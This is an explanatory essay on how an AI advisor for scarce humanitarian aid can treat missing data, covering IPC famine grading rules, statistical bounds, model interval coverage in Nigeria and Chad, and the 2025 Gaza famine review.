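# How an AI advisor should handle scarce-aid allocation when its data are badly incomplete

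## Scarce aid, thin data and the advisor's four possible answers

Humanitarian agencies rarely have enough food, cash or medicine for everyone who needs it, so their staff and governments have to choose who gets help first. They use household surveys, market prices, satellite images and clinic records, and increasingly software that turns such data into forecasts and rankings. The data tend to be worst where need is greatest, because the fighting or flooding that keeps food out of a place usually keeps survey teams out too.

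Suppose a convoy carries a month's rations for 20,000 people, enough for one of four districts. Survey teams visited three of the districts last month and found 35%, 28% and 22% of households badly short of food. Nobody has surveyed the fourth, in the hills, since fighting closed the road in spring, and its last figure, 19%, is eighteen months old. A program that ranks districts by their latest figure would put the hill district last, while one that fills the gap with the average of the other three would give it 28% and tie it for second. Neither program accounts for why the figure is missing, which may be the most useful thing known about the district. If the logistics officer gets no usable advice on the hill district, it will probably receive nothing, as it did last month.

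Aid shortages are getting worse. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027 (WFP, 2026), down from 103 million in 2026 (WFP article reprinted by allAfrica, 2026). As many as 266 million people faced acute hunger in 2025. In the five crises of highest concern (Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, parts of Nigeria, and Yemen), funding for food and nutrition aid fell by 62%, from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, according to *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), a release from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

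### Who decides, and where an advisor comes in

An AI advisor is a system that informs a person's or agency's decision about aid or triage. The choice may be between areas, households or patients, and different people make each kind of decision.

Sending the convoy means choosing between areas. Agencies' country offices usually make that choice with the government, and donors influence it through what they agree to fund. Much of the evidence comes from two systems. In the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), analysts from governments and agencies jointly grade hunger in an area from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (famine), following rules about how much evidence a grade requires. West African countries use a closely related system, the Cadre Harmonisé. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States set up forty years ago and still funds, forecasts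 food crises, often many months ahead. Colin Thomas-Jensen, an adviser at the US aid agency USAID in 2024, recalled in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) that FEWS NET data let planners pick the towns and counties in Sudan's Nuba Mountains where aircraft should drop food.

IPC grades also affect where aid money goes. In a working paper, Kim (2026) traced aid payments to regions of Afghanistan from 2017 to 2022 and compared how funding changed as regions escalated into Phase 4 (emergency) at different times. Funding responded to the escalation but showed no similar immediate response to conflict, food price inflation or severe drought. The study covers one country over six years, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a district that nobody can classify lacks the signal donors act on, even if its drought is severe.

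Somalia already has something close to an advisor at this level. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report Issue 4* (2025) used statistical modelling to assess each district's hunger risk and recorded 41 critical and 61 heightened alerts for November 2025. A later issue from the bureau (2026) listed the ten districts most at risk, including Jowhar and Afgooye. According to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026), these reports supported the first activation of the country's preparedness plan, in February 2026, which released $50 million from a World Bank crisis fund.

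Once a district is on the list, the next step is to choose households. An agency or ministry sets the criteria, and local partners or community committees often draw up or check the names. There are usually more names than the aid can cover. According to Humanitarian Action (2025), the UN's 2026 plan for Somalia aimed to reach 2.4 million of the 4.8 million people it counted as in need, and marked 1.6 million as "hyper prioritized". Software used at this stage relies mostly on mobile phone records. Togo's government used them to target cash payments in its Novissi programme, and during a sudden emergency in 2025 WFP used them to find 70,000 newly displaced people and bring them rations, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026). This method may miss people without phones.

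In triage, a clinician or triage nurse chooses between patients, usually under a written protocol. A typical case is a feeding centre with twelve beds and twenty severely malnourished children. Closures make such cases more likely, and UNICEF told NPR that 205 clinics for malnourished children in Somalia had shut for lack of money. An advisor might rank the children by risk from admission records with half the fields blank. Advice to find out more first is often no use here, because a nurse may have only minutes, whereas a planner choosing between districts may have days to phone someone and fill a gap.

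### The four answers

For each district, household or patient, the advisor can do one of four things.

- To recommend is to propose an allocation without a special warning: "Send the convoy to the riverside district, where last month's survey found 35% of households badly short of food."
- To flag is to give a recommendation together with a specific statement of what is uncertain and why: "Send the convoy to the riverside district, but nobody has surveyed the hill district since the road closed in spring, and need there may be higher."
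- To abstain is to give no recommendation on a case and say what information is lacking: "There is no sound basis for ranking the hill district, because its only survey predates the fighting and there are no recent market prices or clinic admissions."
- To defer is to pass the case to a particular person or team for decision: "Please send the hill district to the field coordinator in the market town, whose local partners were there last week."

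Abstaining and deferring are easy to confuse because the advisor offers no view of its own in either case. An advisor that defers names someone who can decide, generally one of the field staff, who can see things the data do not show. Field staff are the people who work where agencies give the aid, including local partners and community committees. An advisor that abstains explains the gap in the data but does not name anyone to decide the case.

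If the advisor gives no answer on a case, the default applies, which might be last month's allocation, an equal share, or no aid at all. For the hill district the default is no aid, so abstaining has much the same effect as recommending against aid, unless somebody reads the explanation and acts on it. The cases also depend on each other because there is only one convoy, so an advisor that firmly recommends the riverside district and abstains on the hill district has in practice advised on both.

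### What counts as a mistake

Targeting, the choice of which places or households receive aid, can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 400 of them in need, and a programme with 300 places serves 240 households in need and 60 others. Exclusion error is the share of households in need that the programme leaves out, here 160 of 400, or 40%. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not in need, here 60 of 300, or 20%. Even perfect targeting would have missed 100 households in need, because there were only 300 places. The limited budget therefore accounts for 25 percentage points of the exclusion error, and bad choices account for the other 15.

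Inclusion error is much easier to check than exclusion error, because the programme has a list of its 300 recipients and can visit them, but has no list of the people it missed. If a village that nobody surveyed holds another 100 households in need, the true exclusion error is 260 of 500, or 52%, while the inclusion error is unchanged. Missing data can therefore make a programme look better than it is by understating its exclusion error.

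An advisor is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the districts it gives a 70% chance of sliding into crisis should do so. But nobody can score a forecast without checking what happened in the district, so a good record in districts that survey teams can reach is only weak evidence that the advisor's forecasts are well calibrated elsewhere.

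The same caution applies to headline accuracy figures. According to a Center for Global Development post, WFP, working with Google Research, can now forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead "with 95 percent accuracy". The post doesn't define accuracy or break it down by place, so readers can't tell how well the forecast works where nobody has interviewed a household recently, which is where an agency would most want to rely on it.

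### How thin the data have become

There are more such places than there were two years ago. WFP interviewed 1.1 million people in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Only 18 of its offices ran real-time monitoring in 2025, down from 35 in 2022. The Center for Global Development post that gives these figures also describes changes that are harder to see from outside. WFP teams went from two rounds of household surveys a year to one, shrank their samples, and stopped monitoring some areas they thought less vulnerable. Jean-Martin Bauer, who co-wrote the post, directs food security analysis at WFP and is asking donors to fund it. That is a reason to read the appeal with some care, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, and the World Bank uses the same interview totals. All of WFP's data collection costs only about $30 million a year, roughly a quarter of one percent of what the agency needs for 2027.

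The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises, the main annual count of acute hunger, set out to cover 65 countries and territories, but 18 of them had either no data on acute food insecurity or none that met its technical requirements. Coverage was the lowest in a decade. The World Bank combined the report's country list with its own estimates and estimated that 335 million people live in crisis-affected areas across those countries, including about 44 million, or roughly one in eight, in countries without usable data. Early reports from 2026 suggest the decline is continuing. In the March round of the Cadre Harmonisé, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could support the analysis with fresh interviews and measurements.

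Many of the people who collected the data have gone too. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), a UN body that tracks what information is available in each crisis, the UN's refugee agency (UNHCR) and migration agency (IOM) reported at the start of 2026 that they had cut around 40% of their data-related staff. In some places, networks of interviewers and local informants that took years to build no longer exist. In Somalia, IOM covered the whole country in 2024 but expected to collect data in only four or five locations in 2026. More money next year would not quickly restore all of this capacity.

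The Centre for Humanitarian Data, however, found that the availability of up-to-date food security data rose by 14% in 2025, mostly because West African results that were late in 2024 came out on schedule. Agencies also largely managed to keep analysis going in the most severe crises by collecting data less often, in fewer places and by cheaper methods. But the availability measure records only whether a current dataset exists, not how many interviews it is based on. An advisor may therefore see a column of district figures that looks as complete as last year's but is based on one survey round instead of two, or on a regional average instead of district samples.

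Better models can recover some of the information the surveys used to supply, but Bauer and Steven Were Omamo conclude in IFPRI's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) that modelling and remote sensing cannot replace regular data from the ground. The World Bank's data scientists, who build such models, largely agree.

### The gaps in FEWS NET

Some of the recent gaps arose from a funding decision and had nothing to do with access or hunger. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government paused foreign aid. Contractors funded by the US government do much of the network's work, so stop-work orders were enough to halt it. Tanya Boudreau, who leads its analysis team, told NPR (2025) that this was the only time the service had ever been offline. Parts of it returned in mid-April and the website at the end of June. FEWS NET (2025) called the episode "a brief pause in services",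 but the World Bank, which relies on the network's assessments, lost two of the year's three regular cycles and had to base its preliminary hunger estimate for 2025 on the remaining one.

A narrower gap opened in the summer of 2026. In June, FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) had warned of possible famine in southern Somalia if flooding was extreme. By early August, the network's online map showed Somalia as a grey outline without colour-coded grades, and on 14 August a regular brief on food aid needs omitted Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The State Department told NPR that coverage of particular countries has always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities". Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now heads Refugees International, thinks the administration did not want a record of the damage from its own aid cuts. The department also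 promised to resume reporting on all three countries in September, which is where NPR's account ends.

Conditions in Somalia do not explain the blank. The UN put the number of people facing acute food insecurity there at about 6.5 million that summer. Other analysts also kept publishing. The IPC released a Somalia analysis in September, and its *SOMALIA* (2026) records that in November it revised its projection for displaced people around the city of Baidoa, where the risk of famine had receded. Those people remained in Phase 4, and the national total for October to December fell only from 5.4 to 5.3 million, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). An advisor using only FEWS NET would have had no new grade for Somalia in August. If its software treated a missing grade as a low one, the country would have dropped down the list two months after a famine warning.

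## Working out what is missing and what a model can fill in

Before an advisor compares districts, it should list the inputs it has for each one, date them, note who is missing from each input, and ask why. For the hill district, where fighting closed the road in spring, the result might look like this.

| Input | Period it describes | Who is absent | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (19% badly short of food) | Eighteen months ago | Families who have arrived since | Survey teams can't use the road |
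| Market prices | Up to March | People who buy outside the main market | The trader who reported prices has left |
| Clinic admissions | Up to May | Children whose families can't reach a clinic | The only clinic closed for lack of money |
| Reports of fighting | Last week | Villages with no phone signal | Nobody there can report an attack |
| Satellite rainfall | Last ten days | Nobody, but it measures rain and not hunger | Not applicable |
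| Visit by local partners | Last week | Households outside the two villages they reached | They had one day |

Dating an input means finding the period it describes, which may fall well before its publication date. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) uses WFP figures for Nigeria and Chad that pool interviews from the previous 90 days. If the interviews are spread evenly over that period, about five-sixths of those behind a figure published two weeks after an attack took place before the attack.

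Gaps are harder to spot once somebody has filled them. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, assembled monthly records for districts in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. They entered zero where a displacement record was missing, carried the last known food price forward where a price series stopped early, and used the national average where a district had no price of its own. These are ordinary choices when building a training set, but as a result their summary of the dataset lists the yearly displacement figures as 0% missing, and a reader can't tell a year without displacement from one that nobody recorded. An advisor needs the raw inputs, or at least a marker on every value that was filled in.

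People usually have to fill in the last column of the inventory, because a blank doesn't show why the data are missing. Access logs, survey schedules, budget papers and a call to the local partner can explain it.

### Why the reason matters

Statisticians sort missing data by how the absence relates to what they want to measure, using a classification Donald Rubin introduced in 1976.

- Data are missing completely at random when a household's chance of being absent has nothing to do with its need or with anything else about it. A budget cut comes close to this if the agency draws lots to decide which villages to drop. The remaining sample is smaller but still representative.
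- Data are missing at random, given what is seen, when absence depends on things the agency has recorded, such as location, but not on need once it has allowed for those things. A phone survey may fit this description.
- Data are missing not at random when absence depends on the unseen value itself, even after allowing for everything on record. In a besieged town, the blockade that stops food from arriving also stops the survey team.

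The phone survey shows how an agency can correct for the middle kind of gap. Suppose half of a district's households live in town and half in villages, but the survey reaches 300 town households and only 100 village ones because fewer villagers own phones. It finds 10% of the town households and 30% of the village households in crisis. The raw average is 15%, but weighting town and village equally, to match their shares of the district's households, gives 20%. This correction is right only if villagers with phones are about as hungry as villagers without them. If the poorest families sold their phones to buy food, 20% is still too low, and the agency could not tell from the phone data.

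Face-to-face visits can reveal what is missing from phone surveys. In Zimbabwe, researchers used a yearly in-person survey to correct the World Food Programme's frequent phone surveys, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty group. This works only where interviewers can still travel.

A government's refusal to admit surveyors could fall under any of these headings. If a ministry has barred all foreign surveys for years, the refusal is weak evidence about hunger in any particular province. If it barred surveyors from one province the week after clinics there reported a surge in admissions, the refusal is a reason to suspect severe need.

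The gaps left by budget cuts also vary. WFP's cuts fell partly on areas it considered less vulnerable, so the areas missing from its data are probably better off on average, or were when last assessed. Areas missing because of a siege tend to be worse off. A program that applies one rule to every gap, whether it fills in the average or assumes the worst, will get one of these cases wrong.

In the data Machefer and colleagues assembled, the share of records in crisis depended heavily on whether incomplete records were included. With FEWS NET grades as the target, the median share across several rounds of training was 40% for complete records alone and 10% once records with some missing inputs were added. With IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades, the medians were 30% and 42%. The larger sets also include more countries, which may explain some of the change. Still, an analyst who threw out incomplete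 records would have badly misjudged how common crises are, overestimating with FEWS NET grades and underestimating with IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades.

Statistical tests on the recorded data alone cannot determine whether a value's absence depends on the value itself, because that would require the missing values. The advisor therefore has to assume a reason for the gap, state that assumption, and work out how much the answer depends on it.

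### How far the missing people could move the answer

Starting in the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski developed a way to do this. The first step is to work out what the data imply without any assumptions about the people missing from them.

Take a survey that reaches 60% of a district's people and finds 15% of them in crisis, meaning Phase 3 or worse. If *u* is the share of unreached people in crisis, then

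district rate = 0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × *u* = 9% + 0.40 × *u*

The district rate is 9% if none of the people the survey missed are in crisis, and 49% if all of them are. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of people missed, and more interviews with people the survey can already reach will not narrow it. With a simple random sample of 400 reachable people, sampling error would add only about two points at either end.

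The IPC grades an area as in crisis when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. Here the district reaches that line if *u* is at least 27.5%, since 9% + 0.40 × 27.5% = 20%. This threshold is more useful than either bound because somebody in the field may be able to judge whether more than about a quarter of the people beyond the road are in crisis.

Assumptions narrow the range, and each one can fail.

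| Assumption about the unreached 40% | District rate | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% to 49% | Only through errors in the survey itself |
| No better off than the people reached | 15% to 49% | The team skipped them because they had good harvests |
| No better off, and at most twice as likely to be in crisis | 15% to 21% | A siege has cut off only their side of the district |
| At least 30% are in crisis | 21% to 49% | The informants saw only the worst villages |
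| The same as the people reached | 15% | Whatever blocked the team also affects food supplies |

Many standard reports in effect use the assumption in the bottom row when they publish the survey average as the district's rate. That assumption gives the most precise answer, but it is the least believable when fighting caused the gap in the data. Assuming that the unreached are no better off than those surveyed is then much easier to defend. It rules out any rate below 15% but leaves the 20% question open.

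Assuming that at least 30% are in crisis leaves a range 28 points wide, but the whole range lies above 20%, so the grade is the same throughout. An advisor therefore doesn't always need a precise estimate. Suppose a local partner interviews 50 randomly chosen households in the unreached area and finds 25 in crisis. The margin of error is about 14 points either way, which would be poor for a published survey, but even the low end, 36%, is well above 27.5%.

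Ruling a crisis out is harder. If 15% of the people reached are in crisis, a survey would have to reach about 94% of the district's population before the upper bound fell below 20%. Few surveys in a conflict reach close to that share. An advisor that reports "no crisis" from a partial survey is nearly always relying on an assumption, and it should state that assumption.

The current survey reaches nobody in the hill district, so the bounds there run from 0% to 100% and can't help rank it against the other three. Any narrower range has to come from outside the survey, either from field staff or from a model that uses other data, such as rainfall, prices and conditions in neighbouring districts.

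### When a model can stand in for a survey

The World Food Programme already uses models to fill in missing data. Its slides from 2024 describe estimates of current food consumption, called nowcasts, for 56 countries without real-time surveys. The nowcasts come from XGBoost, a method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. The usefulness of such an estimate depends on how reliable the range around it is. Interval coverage, which is how often the true value falls inside the model's stated interval, measures this. About 95% of true values should fall inside a model's 95% intervals.

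Kopp and colleagues ran that check in Nigeria and Chad, using weekly figures from October 2022 to December 2023. Their models estimated the share of households with insufficient food consumption, meaning a score below 35 out of 112 on a scale that combines how varied, frequent and nutritious a household's meals were over the past week. The researchers left whole regions out of the training data, then compared each model's estimates for those regions with WFP's survey results. Leaving out whole regions imitates the hill district's problem much better than hiding a few scattered weeks would, because a model could fill a missing week from the weeks on either side.

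They compared XGBoost with several alternatives, including a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places and nearby weeks tend to have similar values. It expresses the log-odds of poor food consumption in region *i* and week *j* as a sum:

log-odds = baseline + effect of rainfall, prices and so on + *f*(place, week) + *u<sub>i</sub>*

The function *f* varies smoothly over space and time, and *u<sub>i</sub>* represents what is specific to region *i*. For a region with no survey, *u<sub>i</sub>* is unknown, so the model includes the full spread of values estimated for other regions, which widens the interval.

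| Country | Model | Average error (points) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | XGBoost | 5.0 | 25.2% | 3.7 |
| Nigeria | Gaussian process | 4.2 | 99.4% | 33.9 |
| Chad | XGBoost | 5.3 | 19.0% | 3.0 |
| Chad | Gaussian process | 4.7 | 96.8% | 29.4 |

The average errors are close, but the intervals differ. XGBoost's intervals in Nigeria extended less than two points either side of the estimate, while its average error was five, so most true values were bound to fall outside them. To make the intervals, Kopp and colleagues trained XGBoost 100 times on resampled data and measured how much the estimates varied. This method measures how much the fitted model changes from one sample to another, but not how far an unsurveyed region may differ from the training data, which is the main risk here.

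The researchers built the intervals themselves, following WFP's published methods, and used XGBoost for a somewhat different task from the one WFP designed it for, so the results don't measure WFP's published product. There were also fewer independent tests than the thousands of weekly figures, because the data covered only 25 Nigerian states and 22 Chadian provinces, some of the Nigerian states always stayed in the training data, and consecutive 90-day averages share most of their interviews. Adding a few more regions could move the coverage figures by several percentage points, but could hardly close a gap between 25% and 95%.

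The Gaussian process represents its uncertainty more accurately, but its intervals are wide. If it put the hill district at 28%, an interval 34 points wide would run from about 11% to 45%, so the district could be better or worse off than all three of its neighbours. XGBoost's interval would run from about 26% to 30% and would appear to settle the ranking. A planner would probably prefer the narrower interval, which is a good reason for the advisor to check a model's coverage before showing its intervals to anybody.

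The Gaussian process's intervals in Nigeria have 99.4% coverage, so they are wider than they need to be. Adding rainfall, vegetation, conflict and price data cut their average width from 47.6 points to 33.9. In Chad, adding these data barely changed the average width, which was 28.7 points before and 29.4 after, although the paper's text reports a 14% reduction there.

#### Where the tests stop

After testing the model, Kopp and colleagues applied it to southern Nigerian states that WFP did not survey because it considered them fairly stable. The estimates began around 20% and rose through 2023. In Ebonyi and Bayelsa they at times passed 40%, which WFP's scale treats as very high. Without surveys, nobody can say whether the estimates were right. The researchers acknowledge that these states are not missing at random and that the tests may overstate how well the model does there. They argue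 that a model trained on volatile states should err on the safe side by giving intervals that are too wide for calm ones.

That argument depends on why the data are missing. It would fail for a district that surveyors can't enter because of a siege, where a model trained on accessible places would more likely give an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The tests provide little evidence about such districts. Kopp and colleagues left out Borno, Yobe and Adamawa, the north-eastern states at the centre of Nigeria's long insurgency, because WFP pools their interviews over 30 days rather than 90. That was a sensible technical choice, but it excluded the Nigerian states most like a besieged district.

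A model can reasonably stand in for a survey when researchers have tested it on whole places it had not seen, its intervals there contained the true values about as often as they should, and the new place lacks data for much the same reason as the test places appeared to lack it. A model may be suitable for a calm province that a survey skipped to save money, but not for part of a war zone that surveyors couldn't reach because the road was closed. Even when a model is suitable, its interval has to be narrow enough to settle the choice, and a 34-point interval will seldom settle a close ranking.

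Wide intervals can also help an agency decide where to send surveyors. Kopp and colleagues suggest resuming data collection when the top of the interval stays above a danger threshold for a set number of weeks. With intervals as wide as theirs, a 40% threshold would flag many places whose central estimate was only in the mid-twenties, so an agency with money for two survey teams would still have to choose among them.

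The people who build these models mostly agree about their limits. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef, Machefer and colleagues, 2026) calls for selective use alongside expert oversight and recommends improving monitoring and forecasts in the data-rich parts of early warning.

### Forecasting from incomplete records

Machefer and colleagues worked on forecasting whether a district would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later when some of the inputs are missing. Their dataset covers 80 countries, but the grades they were trying to predict exist for only 28 countries from FEWS NET and 49 from the IPC and Cadre Harmonisé. In the combined dataset, 81% of records have no FEWS NET grade and 87% have no IPC or Cadre Harmonisé grade.

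Two of their models accept records with missing values. One, a variant of XGBoost called HistXGBoost in the paper, learns which branch of each decision tree to use when a value is missing. The other, TabPFN, is a neural network that its developers trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Using these models let the researchers train on about 52,000 records with FEWS NET grades in a typical round, compared with 6,000 if they had used only complete records. The models did about as well on this larger set as others did on complete records. But the researchers included only records with up to 20% of inputs missing, so the result doesn't show how well the models would work for a district missing half its inputs.

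#### Compared with repeating the last grade

Hunger grades change slowly, so a forecaster can often be right by repeating the last one. When forecasting three months ahead, this naive method was right 84% of the time for IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades, compared with 87% for TabPFN and 85% for HistXGBoost. For FEWS NET grades it was right 90% of the time, the same as TabPFN and better than HistXGBoost's 87%.

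The models improve more on the naive method when they give probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. TabPFN scored 0.10 against 0.16 for the naive method on IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades, and 0.08 against 0.10 on FEWS NET's. Part of that advantage is automatic, because repeating a grade amounts to predicting 0% or 100% every time, and the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

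But a planner can't repeat the last grade in districts that don't have one. Machefer and colleagues ran a more relevant test for those districts by removing past grades from the inputs. On the fuller dataset, no performance measure fell by more than 7 percentage points. This is the study's most encouraging result for an advisor facing a gap like Somalia's in August 2026, because it suggests that weather, prices and other indicators carry much of the same information.

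This evidence is weaker for the hill district. Removing a past grade from a well-documented district leaves all its other data in place, while a closed road tends to remove several inputs at once. Kopp and colleagues held out whole districts, but each of these tests used later months instead, so a model could have learned about the same districts from earlier years. The researchers could also score a forecast only where analysts eventually issued a grade, and that grade may itself be biased.

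The data end in May 2024, before FEWS NET went offline and before WFP's largest survey cuts, so the usual reasons for a blank may also have changed. HistXGBoost learned how to treat missing prices and surveys from the earlier years. If blanks used to result mainly from fighting and now often result from a lack of money, its predictions could be too high or too low.

#### Where crises are rare

Results varied widely by country. For Nigeria, which had over 11,000 test records, HistXGBoost had an area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) of 0.429 on IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades.

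PR-AUC is calculated by ranking all the records by predicted risk and working down the list, raising an alarm for each. Precision is the share of alarms so far that were right, and recall is the share of all crises caught so far. PR-AUC averages precision over every level of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of records that are crises. In Nigeria that share was 9.2%, so the model's score of 0.429 was far better than chance, but a planner working down the list would on average have raised more false alarms than correct ones. In Chad the model scored 0.104 where chance would give 0.068, so its ranking was close to useless.

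High scores should be read with the same care. Haiti scored 1.000, but 99.6% of its records were crises, so a random ranking would have done almost as well. With FEWS NET grades, crises in Nigeria were even rarer, at 6.5%, yet the model scored 0.691, so rarity doesn't fully explain the scores.

Emergencies (Phase 4 or worse) were rarer still, and none of the models forecast them satisfactorily. This is a serious gap for allocation, because it was the move into Phase 4 that brought more money to regions of Afghanistan, and an advisor with one convoy needs to distinguish districts in an emergency from those in less severe need.

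The model may be particularly weak at forecasting crises caused by sudden fighting. Machefer and colleagues estimated that an unusually violent month raises a district's chance of crisis three months later by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database. Yet conflict events were among the inputs that affected the model's forecasts least. It relied much more on price levels and a yearly national risk index, which separate poor, crisis-prone places from others but hardly change when a road closes.

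### What "95 percent accuracy" could mean

The 30-day forecasts by the World Food Programme (WFP) and Google are credited with "95 percent accuracy," but it remains unclear what that figure measures. The agency's *WFP Releases HungerMap Live*, which announced the platform and its Google-supported forecasts for 16 hunger hotspots, gives no accuracy figure.

The accuracy figure could mean very different things. It could be 100 minus the average error in percentage points. By that measure, XGBoost was 95% accurate in Nigeria, although only a quarter of the true values fell inside its intervals in the same test. It could be the share of areas placed in the right category, in which case a model should be compared with simply repeating FEWS NET's last grade, which is right 90% of the time over three months and probably more often over 30 days. Or it could be the share of true values that fall inside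 the model's intervals, which would suggest good calibration but wouldn't show whether those intervals were 3 points wide or 34.

Thirty days is also a short horizon for this sort of data. If the forecast is of a 90-day average, like those WFP publishes for Nigeria and Chad, two-thirds of the period it covers has already passed when the forecast is made, so repeating today's figure would come close to the actual value.

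WFP's staff find the tools useful. According to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), they used HungerMap Live to identify urgent need in Somalia's Burhakaba district and then gave food to 48,000 people there. The article adds that the platform can't replace assessment on the ground. It gives no count of districts where the tools missed a crisis or raised a false alarm, so its example doesn't establish an error rate.

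The 95% may not apply to places like the hill district. In 2024 WFP ran its forecasting models, as opposed to its nowcasts, only in countries where it had real-time surveys. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (Herteux, Raeth and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same monitoring system for its 60-day forecasts for Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. If the newer forecasts also need recent interviews, they will be least available where surveys have stopped. WFP could clear this up by publishing the average error for each district next to the error from repeating the last figure, with separate results for districts with no interviews in the past three months.

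## How famine analysts grade thin evidence and when they decline to classify

Since the IPC began in Somalia in 2004, its analysts have been grading places that survey teams can't reach. They have written rules for when thin evidence is enough for a grade, when a grade needs a warning, when to give no grade, and when to pass a case to outside experts. An AI advisor has roughly the same four options, and there is now a record of how they work in practice.

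### Three thresholds, and a separate grade for the evidence

IPC analysts can classify an area as in famine (Phase 5) when conditions there pass three thresholds together:

- Food: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- Malnutrition: at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height.
- Deaths: at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

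In a town of 100,000 people, the third threshold means 20 deaths a day, not counting deaths from violence. To measure all three, survey teams have to weigh children and ask families about recent deaths, which is rarely possible during a siege. The IPC therefore grades the quality of the evidence separately from the severity of the hunger. The definitions below come from an IPC fact sheet (2024) and its *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021).

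| Label | What analysts need | What it means for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear evidence that conditions have passed all three thresholds | Famine is happening |
| Famine with reasonable evidence ("Famine Likely" until 2022) | Clear evidence on two thresholds and a reasoned judgement that conditions have probably passed the third | Famine is probably happening |
| Risk of famine | A realistic chance that events turn out worse than the main forecast | Famine could happen, but this is not a classification and comes with no headcount |
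| Inadequate evidence | Less evidence than the minimum for any grade | Unknown, shown in grey on the map |

The manual also specifies how good the evidence must be. Analysts score each piece of evidence R2 if it is reliable, R1 if its method is weak or it is somewhat out of date, and R0 if it comes from a hurried visit to a place with little or no access. A full famine classification normally needs R2 evidence on all three outcomes and at least four supporting items. Famine Likely needs only R1 evidence on two outcomes, again with at least four supporting items.

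Analysts who find that famine is likely, but have too little evidence to confirm it, must call for immediate large-scale action, just as they would for a confirmed famine. They must also ask for more data.

### Places that nobody can enter

These rules would leave many besieged towns without a grade, so the manual has looser rules for areas with little or no access. There, analysts can work with R0 evidence on two of the three outcomes (all three for famine), plus two R1 items from the same season. They can collect evidence on helicopter visits of a few hours, by measuring the arms of children who have just walked out of the area, or by counting graves. The data should be no more than three to five months old, and analysts need data from at least three sites before they describe a whole district.

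The hill district would just miss this standard because local partners reached two villages last week, one short of the minimum. Visiting a third and measuring the arms of children who arrive in the market town from the hills could make a grade possible.

Analysts mark a grade reached this way with a special symbol on the map, keep its period of validity short and publish no population table, since a precise headcount would suggest knowledge that nobody has. If the evidence fails even the looser rules, they colour the area grey, while white marks areas that nobody tried to analyse. Software that treats both colours as blank loses this distinction.

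Before a country team can publish a famine classification, the Famine Review Committee, a panel of four to six independent specialists, must check whether the evidence supports it. Disagreement among the country's analysts or a request from an IPC partner agency can also trigger a review. A review usually takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*.

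The August 2025 review of Gaza took 18 days from activation to publication. The committee estimated that child malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks, and at that pace it would rise by more than half during the review. A review that long may be worthwhile for a finding that governments will contest, but it is far too slow to guide a convoy that leaves this week.

### North Gaza, August 2025

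On 22 August 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded with reasonable evidence that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine. The committee judged conditions in neighbouring North Gaza to be similar or worse but recommended not classifying it.

| | Gaza Governorate | North Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Households with poor food consumption, July | 87% | 94% |
| Households reporting very severe hunger, July | 36% | 28% |
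| Households in Phase 5, as the analysis team estimated | 30% | 40% |
| Child malnutrition | Above the threshold for arm measurements | Too little evidence to grade |
| Deaths from hunger and disease | Committee inferred that they had passed the threshold | No conclusion |
| Committee's decision | Famine with reasonable evidence | Not classified |

Both places were well past the food threshold. But reasonable evidence requires clear evidence on two thresholds, and North Gaza had it on only one because there was too little data on its children.

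The committee had other options. Under the 2021 manual, it may support a finding of Famine Likely on indirect or less reliable evidence in extreme circumstances, using expert judgement. It could also have graded North Gaza "at least Phase 4", since the analysis team had already put the area in Phase 4 and asked whether it belonged in Phase 5. The team had used "at least Phase 4" for Gaza Governorate while it waited for the review. Readers of the committee's report learn that North Gaza was in a terrible state and urgently needed a full assessment, but a spreadsheet of the grades alone would have an empty cell for it.

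#### Israel's objections

Israel's foreign ministry rejected the Gaza finding. It accused the IPC of cutting the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for this report alone and of ignoring the death rate.

The first charge is wrong about the rules. The 30% threshold applies to weight for height, which nobody had been able to survey in Gaza. The 2021 manual already allowed analysts to base a finding of Famine Likely on arm measurements, with a threshold of 15%, and every IPC analysis of Gaza since October 2023 had relied on arm measurements. This threshold is lower because arm measurements usually identify fewer children as malnourished than weight for height does. Surveys elsewhere in the Middle East had found malnutrition rates about 1.9 times as high by weight for height, so 15% by arm measurement corresponds to roughly 29% by weight for height.

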